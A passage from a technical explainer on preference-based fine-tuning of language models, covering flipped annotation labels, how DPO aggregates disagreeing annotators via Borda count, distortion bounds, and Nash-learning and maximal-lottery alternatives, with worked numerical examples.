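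A second experiment used the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Kallus generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and simulated choices from those scores. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the methods again earned similar rewards under a logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the link became less logistic. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable alternative, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier. The evidence is limited to four replications, with 64 evaluation prompts and 100 training batches of four pairs each, and Kallus advises reading the plotted rewards only qualitatively. Both experiments impose a non-logistic link, so they do not measure how far real annotators depart from the logistic one.

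### Flipped labels

Some upsets are mistakes. An annotator may click the wrong button or misread the instructions, so that the record reverses the choice they meant to make. If this happens with probability ε, regardless of the pair, a appears as the winner either because the annotator preferred a and the label is right, or because the annotator preferred b and the label is wrong:

P(a recorded over b) = (1 − ε) · σ(gap) + ε · (1 − σ(gap)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(gap).

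*Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) explains that random error in the outcome biases the estimates in a logit model, whereas in linear regression it only makes them less precise. Flipping choices with probability ε pulls every choice probability towards one half and caps it at 1 − ε. With ε = 0.25, even an infinite gap produces only a 75% win rate, which DPO fits with a gap of 1.10.

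The formula shows why the triangle has two possible explanations. Half the annotators could have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 while the other half choose at random, or all the choices could come from one reward function with those values and a quarter of the labels flipped. An indifferent annotator picks either response half the time, so the mixed population's choice probability is 0.5 · σ(gap) + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5 · σ(gap), which gives 0.690 for the two gaps of 2 and 0.741 for the gap of 4. A flip rate of ε has the same effect as a share 2ε of indifferent annotators. Anonymous data cannot distinguish the two explanations, but repeated labels from the same people could, because indifference would show up as random choices by particular annotators.

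The right policy depends on which account is true. In this example, β = 1 and the reference policy makes the three responses equally likely. If a quarter of the labels are mistakes, the rewards are 4, 2 and 0, and the optimal policy is (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). If half the annotators are indifferent and everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit, the average utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and the policy that maximizes average utility minus the penalty is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). DPO, which allows for neither mistakes nor indifference, gives (0.55, 0.29, 0.16) when the three pairs are equally common.

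### When the flip rate can be estimated

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, allowed different error rates in each direction. Let α₀ be the probability of recording a win for the first option when the person chose the second, and α₁ the probability of the opposite mistake. The recorded probability of a win for the first option is then

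α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) · F(gap)

where F is the link. An annotator who clicks the left-hand button when in doubt would make these two rates unequal.

A researcher can estimate both rates along with the preferences, without outside data, as long as α₀ + α₁ is less than 1. For symmetric flips, this means ε is below one half. The condition is needed because replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing every gap gives the same probabilities.

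Estimating ε also requires pairs with different reward gaps. A single pair with a 69% split fits ε = 0 with a gap of 0.80, or ε = 0.25 with a gap of 2. If there is one reward function and the link is logistic, the three probabilities in the triangle determine ε, since 0.25 is the only value below one half that fits them. But using them to estimate ε leaves the developer with no way to check additivity. With one pair per prompt, the developer has to estimate ε through parameters that the prompts share, relying particularly on pairs with gaps so large that any choice of the lower-reward response must be a mistake.

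The result depends on knowing the link F. If F is unknown, a constant flip rate ε can be treated as part of its shape, because ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(gap) increases with the gap. Kallus's methods can therefore handle a constant flip rate without estimating it. IPO also tolerates a constant flip rate, because flips multiply every difference in win rates by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as increasing τ.

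A more direct way to estimate the flip rate is to include pairs with an obvious winner. If annotators get 10 out of 200 wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Applying this estimate to all pairs assumes that annotators make mistakes as often on hard pairs as on easy ones.

### Losses that need the flip rate

Label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, dates from 2023. Robust DPO, or rDPO, followed in 2024. The developer has to supply ε for both. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded choice and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Then

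cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the second formula and notes that its denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

The plus and minus signs have opposite effects. If the true gap is 2 and ε is 0.25, the better response is chosen in 69% of the records.

| Loss | Fitted gap, unlimited judgements | Fitted gap, one judgement |
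|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | Grows without limit |
| cDPO | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| rDPO | 2.00 | Grows without limit |

cDPO keeps the gap finite when choices never vary. But it mixes in reversed labels when the data already contain them, so it shrinks the gap a second time. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the flips and recovers the true gap on average. With a single judgement, however, its loss has no lower bound, because widening the gap makes the subtracted term grow indefinitely.

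rDPO is also sensitive to overstating ε. If the true flip rate is 10% and the gap is 2, the better response wins 80% of the records. Supplying 5% gives a fitted gap of 1.65. Supplying 25% implies a true win rate of 111%, which is impossible, and the fitted gap is infinite.

Published advice on ε varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20% to 40%. The second range includes ambiguous preferences as well as mistakes, so it isn't a range for ε alone.

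### Correcting labels one at a time

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on features of the pair, such as length. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the current policy's gap to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) deals with deliberate flips by removing the pairs that most influence training.

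*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, which gives each recorded choice a weight w between 0 and 1. If the policy assigns probability p to the recorded choice, RW-DPO replaces p with w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p). A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 ignores the choice, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy strongly contradicts the recorded choice.

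There is also a proven limit on all such methods for detecting flipped labels. Even if the true reward gap between two responses is known, and the label is equally likely to be right or flipped, the best guess from one judgement about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|gap|)). This is the chance that someone genuinely prefers the lower-reward response. Finding every flip in a dataset of n records requires gaps of about log n. For 20,000 records that is 9.9, which means the better response wins 99.995% of the time.

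The difficulty remains at more realistic flip rates. If 10% of labels are flipped and annotators truly prefer a to b 90% of the time, a record in which b wins is equally likely to be a flipped label or a genuine preference for b.

Luo and colleagues flipped some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. The table shows how often a reward model scored each trained model's responses higher than those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, averaged over three seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of added flips.

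| Method | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO does worse than ordinary DPO, as its double shrinkage would suggest. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO hold steady, but probably not because they find the flips. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than their share of the data. RW-DPO did better, with 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet it missed about 70% of the flips and its win rate was almost the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips had been added. They may be correcting mistakes in the original labels, or simply limiting how far the policy moves on pairs it finds hard to fit.

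In simulations with known preference weights, Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random and found that RW-DPO cut the relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.38. But the angle between the fitted and true weights was 0.38 radians for both methods, so the gain was almost entirely in the overall scale. A developer who tunes β or sets a KL limit would already correct much of the scale error.

When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the fitted direction was much worse, and none of the methods tested came close to correcting for these mistakes. DPO's angle was 0.59 and RW-DPO's was 0.57, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels.

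### How consistent annotators are

In most preference datasets, no one judges the same pair twice, so there is no direct evidence of consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked instead at two datasets in which people rated single items from 0 to 100. They found cases where one annotator had rated two very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, and in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were.

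One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical text and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. They attributed another 14, including conflicting ratings of a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, to preferences the annotator constructed on the spot. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings.

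The figures don't translate directly into a flip rate for DPO. Someone whose use of the scale shifts from 60 to 80 may still choose the same response from a pair every time. The similar prompts in PluriHarms also differed in wording, and the analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices, and that an annotator who picks response *a* in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. A random utility model describes that annotator well.

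The model fits less well when errors lean one way. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A constant, symmetric flip rate can shrink a majority but never reverse it, so it cannot explain the changed verdicts. The result doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

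Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer every time a comparison is repeated, and the fitted reward would still mix the two meanings. Asking annotators to explain a sample of their choices would reveal this, while collecting more choices under the same instructions would not.

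## What one model recovers when annotators disagree

Annotators can each have clear preferences and still disagree. DPO fits one reward function to all their choices, so it has to combine their preferences, even though the developer never picks a rule for doing so.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or the purpose of the comparison. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't receive the criterion used for each one.

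Siththaranjan and colleagues trained explicit reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The helpfulness model did so 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%, so the combined model follows neither set of instructions.

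### Why a mixture has no single reward

Suppose each annotator type follows a Bradley–Terry model. The population's choice probability is then the average of the types' probabilities. But additivity is a condition on log-odds, and the log-odds of an average probability usually differ from the average of the log-odds. This is why additivity failed for the triangle with the indifferent annotators.

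A much smaller disagreement is enough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator, whose rewards for three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). The two types differ only in how much they like the third response.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Population | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second over first | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
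| Third over second | 73.1% | 88.1% | 80.6% | 1.42 |
| Third over first | 88.1% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 2.40 |

Additivity would require 2.42 in the last row. The discrepancy is so small that detecting it would take nearly 300,000 judgements of each pair. A developer therefore can't rely on the triangle test to reveal that annotators differ.

### DPO ranks responses by Borda count

When no reward fits the choices, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this model ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a response beats another drawn from the responses used for comparison. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO's implicit reward.

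The proof is short. Let D(c) be the probability that the developer draws response c for a comparison, and let r̂ be the implicit reward. The Borda count of a is

B(a) = Σ_c D(c) · P(a over c),

where a draw of a itself counts as half a win.

1. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in r̂(a) makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_c D(c) · σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = B(a). The model's average predicted win rate for each response therefore equals the actual one.
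2. Define G(t) = Σ_c D(c) · σ(t − r̂(c)). This is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t.
3. Step 1 now reads G(r̂(a)) = B(a). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher implicit reward, and the reverse also holds.

In the triangle with the indifferent annotators, a beats b 69.0% of the time and c 74.1% of the time, while the fitted rates are 65.2% and 77.9%. Both fitted rates are wrong, but their average matches the actual average of 71.6%.

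The theorem makes no assumption about how annotators choose, but it restricts how the developer samples responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely. Shirali and colleagues allow any distribution D, as long as the developer draws both responses from it independently. If strong responses are mostly compared with other strong responses, a good one can have a low win rate and still receive a high reward, because G is no longer the same for every response.

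The policy must also be able to give each response any probability. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so step 1 holds only for combinations of responses and the ranking can differ from the Borda count. With only one pair per prompt, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote.

The proof also assumes unlimited data and a loss with a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee the minimum by adding a small penalty on the size of the rewards, which doesn't change the ranking result. The result applies to the implicit reward, not to the policy's probabilities, which also depend on the reference policy.

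### Borda count and average utility

If annotators never make mistakes and the developer samples responses uniformly, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each annotator's ranking, averaged across annotators. An annotator's favorite response gets the top percentile whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to the others, so the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of the utilities themselves would.

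The two rankings agree when disagreement affects all responses in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when annotators' deviations from each response's average utility are independent and identically distributed across responses, and the distribution meets a mild condition. The deviations are unlikely to have the same distribution when some responses are controversial and others are not.

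They also show that the rankings can differ even if the majority is right about every pair:

| | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of annotators, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Here 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c and 90% prefer b to c, so each majority picks the response with the higher average utility. But b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so often.

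Other ways of processing the same data can't solve the problem in general. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. The choices split evenly, as they would if b were worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other. The average utility of b is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so any method that uses only anonymous choices will get the average wrong in at least one case.

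### A ranking that depends on sampling

Another of Shirali and colleagues' examples has two equally common types and three responses. The last two rows of the table give the policies for β = 1 when the reference policy makes the responses equally likely.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
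| Borda count, uniform sampling | 52.4% | 50.7% | 46.8% |
| Policy for average reward | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DPO policy | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The second response has the highest average reward, but DPO favours the first. DPO also spreads probability much more evenly across the responses, because the two annotator types' opposing choices almost cancel out.

Whether DPO gets the top response right depends on how often the third one appears. The second response narrowly beats the first, with 50.2% of choices, but the first beats the third more often (57.5%) than the second does (52.0%). Shirali and colleagues keep the first two equally likely and raise the probability of drawing the third from 2% to 4%. The share of pairs that include the third response then rises from about 8% to 14%, leaving out pairs that match a response with itself. DPO starts ranking the first response above the second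 when the probability of drawing the third reaches 3.7%.

At that point, the fitted rewards for the first two responses are almost equal, so the switch barely changes the policy. DPO's larger error is failing to recover the strength of the average preference. Under uniform sampling, the fitted gap is 0.07 in favour of the first response, while the gap in average reward is 0.5 in favour of the second. With β = 0.1, DPO makes the first response about twice as likely as the second, whereas the policy for average reward makes the second about 148 times as likely as the first.

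More data does not help, because these results already assume unlimited data covering every pair. Noisier choices do help, since DPO ranks the second response first under uniform sampling if both types' noise scales double. Type B prefers the second response to the first more strongly than type A prefers the first to the second. At the original noise scale, though, both types choose their preferred response almost every time, 99.8% for type B and 99.3% for type A. With twice the noise, the rates are 95.3% and 92.4%, so the difference in strength is easier to see.

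### Compromise answers

Borda count can also favour a response that nobody feels strongly about. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because two of the three types prefer it to any given alternative. It wins only 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, because types A and B choose their favourites more reliably than the other readers choose the medium summary over those favourites.

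Shirali and colleagues built an example from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning as three types, and used the logit formula to convert each group's answers into rewards. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count under uniform sampling, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the Borda winner.

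They then examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. For 306 of them, changing the sampling probabilities could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the total probability was enough to change the ranking. But on most questions, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the groups' answers were so similar.

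The surveys are an imperfect stand-in for preference data because respondents described themselves rather than comparing pairs of responses. The conversion to rewards also assumes that everyone in a political group has the same preferences and that their answers differ only by chance. If each person's answer is fixed, the variation within a group is disagreement rather than noise, and the calculated rewards no longer measure how strongly anyone feels.

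In an experiment with a language model, Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. An explicit reward model trained on the anonymous choices ranked 89.6% of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 67.4% for DPO. Both methods target the same Borda ranking, so disagreement between the types probably explains only a minority of DPO's errors here.

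### A third option that reverses the choice

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues trained a small language model to name a colour (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, 2025). In their simulated population, three people in five prefer blue, then red, then green, and the other two prefer red, then green, then blue. In data comparing only red and blue, 60% of choices favour blue. After training on these data with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning, the model almost always answered blue.

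Adding green to the comparisons made the policy switch to red, even though nobody had changed their mind about red and blue. Red always beats green, whereas blue beats green only 60% of the time, so each set of five rankings gives red seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two. This violates Arrow's version of IIA. Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar failure by adding a copy of an existing response, but here the added option is different from the others.

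The experiment used 2,048 synthetic comparisons and Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The near-total switch depends on strong optimization, because the theory assumes a negligible KL penalty. With unlimited data from the same population, β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO would give red a probability of 0.51, blue 0.38 and green 0.11. Red's fitted reward is only 0.31 higher than blue's, but with β = 0.1 this difference would make red 21 times as likely as blue.

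### How far average utility can fall

These examples don't show how bad the outcome can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from the study of voting rules. A method's distortion is the highest average utility of any policy within a given KL limit, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited data, in the worst case across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that no average utility is lost, and a distortion of 3 means that the policy may achieve only a third of the possible average utility.

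In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses response x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The number κ measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's β.)

They compare DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy within the same KL limit. Let

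M = (κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

This is about 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10.

| | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least M | At least M |
| DPO, or reward model plus reinforcement learning | At most M², and at least about κ when κ is large | At least exponential in κ |
| Nash learning | M | M |

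No method can do better than M if each person provides only one comparison. Suppose κ = 5, and 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly evenly, so the data give almost no indication of which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, while each of the others averages 0.08. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will usually miss the special one.

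The guarantee for Nash learning relies on bounding the logistic function by straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of the right-hand side must then also be at least zero, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. The ratio 1/(4ℓ) equals M.

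Noise in the choices therefore reduces the distortion. When κ is small, win rates are almost proportional to differences in utility, so averaging them is nearly the same as averaging utilities, and M approaches 1. When κ is large, choices carry little information about the strength of a preference, and M is close to κ/2.

### Why a KL limit makes DPO worse

DPO can do much worse under a KL limit because its ranking of two responses may depend mostly on how they compare with a third response that the policy can rarely produce. The following example adapts Gölz and colleagues' construction to κ = 5.

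| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Win rate against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

When people compare a and b directly, they choose a 71% of the time. But suppose 99% of the responses the developer draws are c. The Borda counts of a and b then come almost entirely from comparisons with c, and b ranks above a because it beats c more often.

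This matters only if the policy can't produce c, which is far better than a or b. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its probability evenly between a and b. A KL limit of log 2 then allows the policy to put nearly all its probability on a or on b, but not on c. Maximizing the fitted reward within this limit leads to b, which has less than a sixth of the average utility of a.

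Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with κ in cases like this, where the compared responses differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. It is still unknown how bad the distortion can be when the two distributions are the same, so drawing comparisons from the reference policy is sensible but hasn't been proven to solve the problem. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion can be unlimited, whatever κ is, if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

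A policy that is good on average may also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, presented a version of Nash learning that achieves the bound M in every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, because it can give different groups different responses.

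### The case for average utility

Distortion is defined with average utility as the goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for this goal from what choices can determine. Adding a constant to all of one annotator type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so the choices can't determine the constant. A rule for combining the types' rewards should therefore rank the responses the same way whatever these constants are.

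Many attractive rules fail this test. In the earlier example, the first two responses have rewards of 6 and 1 for type A and 3 and 9 for type B. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worse-off type picks the first response, whose lower reward is 3, over the second, whose lower reward is 1. If we add 10 to both of type A's rewards, the choices stay the same, but the lower rewards become 3 and 9, so the rule picks the second response.

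Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) passes this test. The ranking must stay the same when a constant is added to any type's rewards, so the difference between two responses' combined scores can depend only on the differences in each type's rewards. Score differences must also add up, so the difference between responses A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Only linear functions do this, among well-behaved ones. Weighting the types by their share of the population gives the average reward. Any other weights would count some people more than others, which Shirali and colleagues think would need a strong justification.

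The proof considers only rules that score a response from the rewards for that response alone. Borda count also gives the same ranking whatever the constants are, as Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, but it is outside the theorem because a response's score depends on the other responses. Majority voting is outside the theorem for the same reason. The theorem is a good argument against rules such as helping the worst-off type when choices are the only evidence, but it doesn't show that average utility is better than a vote.

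A stronger reason to prefer average utility is that it accounts for how much people care. Suppose 90% of annotators slightly prefer response A to response B, with rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the other 10% find A offensive, with rewards of −10 for A and 0.5 for B. A's average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for B, but A still wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO, majority voting and Nash learning all favour A.

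### The case for majority and game-theoretic rules

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that if most people put blue first, the model should answer blue. They propose the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time against any other. When one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. When majorities form a cycle, it divides the probability among the responses in the cycle. Nash learning without a KL limit gives the same result.

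In their simulations, a method of this kind answered blue whether or not the data included green. For three people whose rankings of the colours formed a cycle, it gave each colour a probability of about a third, while the policy trained on an explicit reward gave nearly all its probability to one colour.

Such rules need only pairwise win rates, which anonymous data supply. They also make some kinds of manipulation pointless. In the colour example, the three people who prefer blue could pretend to like green better than red. Red's wins would fall from seven to four and green's would rise from two to five, leaving blue first with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive whenever a developer fits a single reward to their choices. Under the maximal lottery, these three people have no reason to pretend, because blue wins when everyone answers truthfully.

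However, blue isn't obviously the right answer. Red is the first or second choice of all five people, while two of them put blue last. If those two strongly dislike blue and the other three would be almost as happy with red, then red, which Borda count selects, is better on average. The rankings alone don't show how strong these preferences are, so they can't determine which color is better.

Someone who cares about average utility may still choose Nash learning, because its worst case is better than DPO's. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that average utility can give great influence to a small group with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. This may worry someone who cares about majorities.

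Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and policy question. They mention that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and that people may not have anything like a reward function for some questions. They also advise against treating a trained policy as a statement of what the population wants.

### Each person's unit

Average utility has a deeper problem because a person's choices determine only their utilities divided by their noise scale, so two people's rewards may be in different units. The theorem about weighted sums doesn't address this, since its proof allows each type's zero point to vary but gives every type the same noise scale. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. also assume that everyone is equally consistent.

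Suppose that in the three-response example type A is twice as noisy as type B, and type A's utilities are also twice as large as the rewards in the table. Type A's choices are the same as before, but the utilities are now (12, 2, 8) for type A and (3, 9, 4) for type B, with averages of 7.5, 5.5 and 6. The first response is now best on average, so DPO's ranking, which looked like a mistake, is correct about the top response. Even a developer who knew each type's choice probabilities exactly could not tell which situation was real.

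An unadjusted average of the fitted rewards weights each person's utility by the inverse of their noise scale. Someone with a noise scale of 0.5 counts four times as much as someone with a noise scale of 2. There is little reason to think consistent choosers have more at stake. An annotator who always picks the shorter response may be much more consistent than one who weighs accuracy against tone, and a program that gives the same answer every time would have unlimited weight.

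Borda count and majority voting reduce this problem because no annotator can contribute more than one full vote to a comparison. They do not remove it, because an inconsistent annotator's choices split almost evenly and so have little effect on the win rates, while a consistent annotator's choices nearly always go the same way.

Another convention is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. Consistent choosers then have no advantage, but someone who barely cares about the outcome counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. In the three-response example, this convention gives the first two responses the same average, 0.5. The same choices can therefore favour the second response, the first or neither, depending on how the developer compares one person's utility with another's. A measurement outside the choices, such as editing time,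 could provide a common unit, but only if a minute is worth about the same to everyone.

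## What it takes to recover average or individual preferences

Suppose half of all annotators like formal responses and the other half dislike them just as much. Their choices between any two responses will split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about formality. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use a population of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that single pairwise choices don't determine how preferences vary between people.

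In their model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as formality and length. An annotator whose weights, or tastes, are θ chooses response a over response b with probability σ(θ·z), where z is the features of a minus those of b. The population's choice probability is the average over annotators, E[σ(θ·z)].

### What single choices hide

Opposite tastes also cancel when the people who hold them make up only part of the population. If 70% of annotators have tastes θ and 30% have tastes −θ, the probability of choosing a is 0.3 + 0.4 · σ(θ·z). The probability is the same if 40% have tastes θ and the other 60% are either indifferent or evenly divided over something else, such as humour.

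Mean taste is 0.4θ in all three populations, and an expansion of the logistic function shows why this much survives. For small u,

σ(u) = 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + …

After the 1/2, only odd powers appear. Averaging over annotators gives

P(a over b) = 1/2 + E[θ·z]/4 − E[(θ·z)³]/48 + …

Near-ties, meaning pairs with almost identical features, identify mean taste because the slope of the choice probability at z = 0 is E[θ]/4. The average of (θ·z)², which we would need to measure the spread of tastes, does not appear in the expansion of that probability around z = 0.

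The following example adapts one from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). Suppose 70% of annotators have a taste of 1 for formality and 30% have a taste of −5, so the mean is −0.8. The last column gives the taste a Bradley–Terry model would fit to pairs with each difference in formality.

| Difference in formality | Share choosing the more formal response | Fitted taste |
|---|---|---|
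| 2 | 61.7% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 51.4% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | −0.77 |

Only the smallest difference gives an estimate close to −0.8, and the two largest give the wrong sign. Aouad and colleagues explain this bias for normally distributed feature differences. In that case, the fitted tastes are proportional to a weighted average of people's tastes, where each person's weight is the average slope of the logistic function at their reward gaps. People with strong tastes have large gaps, where the curve is nearly flat, so they count for less. When everyone's gaps are close to zero, the slope is about 1/4 for everyone, so people count almost equally.

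### Why near-ties are not an easy solution

This result is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous choices can't reveal the ranking by average reward for any continuous link function, because their proof lets each annotator type assign any reward to any response. Without limits on those rewards, the developer can't tell from an even split that two responses are nearly tied for everyone, since a pair that people strongly disagree about can also split evenly. For example, a 51.4% split on a single pair could come from the population above or from people who all have a taste of 0.06. The linear model removes this ambiguity by specifying how each person's reward gap shrinks as the responses become more alike.

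Near-ties also require many judgements. With n judgements of pairs that differ by z, the standard error of the estimated mean is about 2/(z√n), so a difference one-tenth as large needs 100 times as many judgements for the same precision. In the example, a test at the 5% level with 80% power would need about 5,300 judgements at a difference of 0.1 to establish that the mean is negative. Larger differences reduce the sampling error but increase the bias. When the difference is chosen to minimise the total error, halving that error takes about eight times as much data.

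The slope of 1/4 also assumes that noise doesn't depend on how similar the responses are. If similar responses share some of their noise, like Debreu's two buses, choices between them are more decisive and the slope is steeper, while flipped labels make it shallower. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses when they are similar, so a developer might use near-ties to measure preferences but not to train the policy.

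### Choices among three responses

Choices among three responses can reveal how much annotators' tastes vary. Suppose all the responses have the same features, so that annotators choose each with probability p. The second derivative of a response's choice probability with respect to its utility is then p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero for two responses (p = 1/2) but 2/27 for three (p = 1/3). The average of (θ·z)² therefore affects choices among three.

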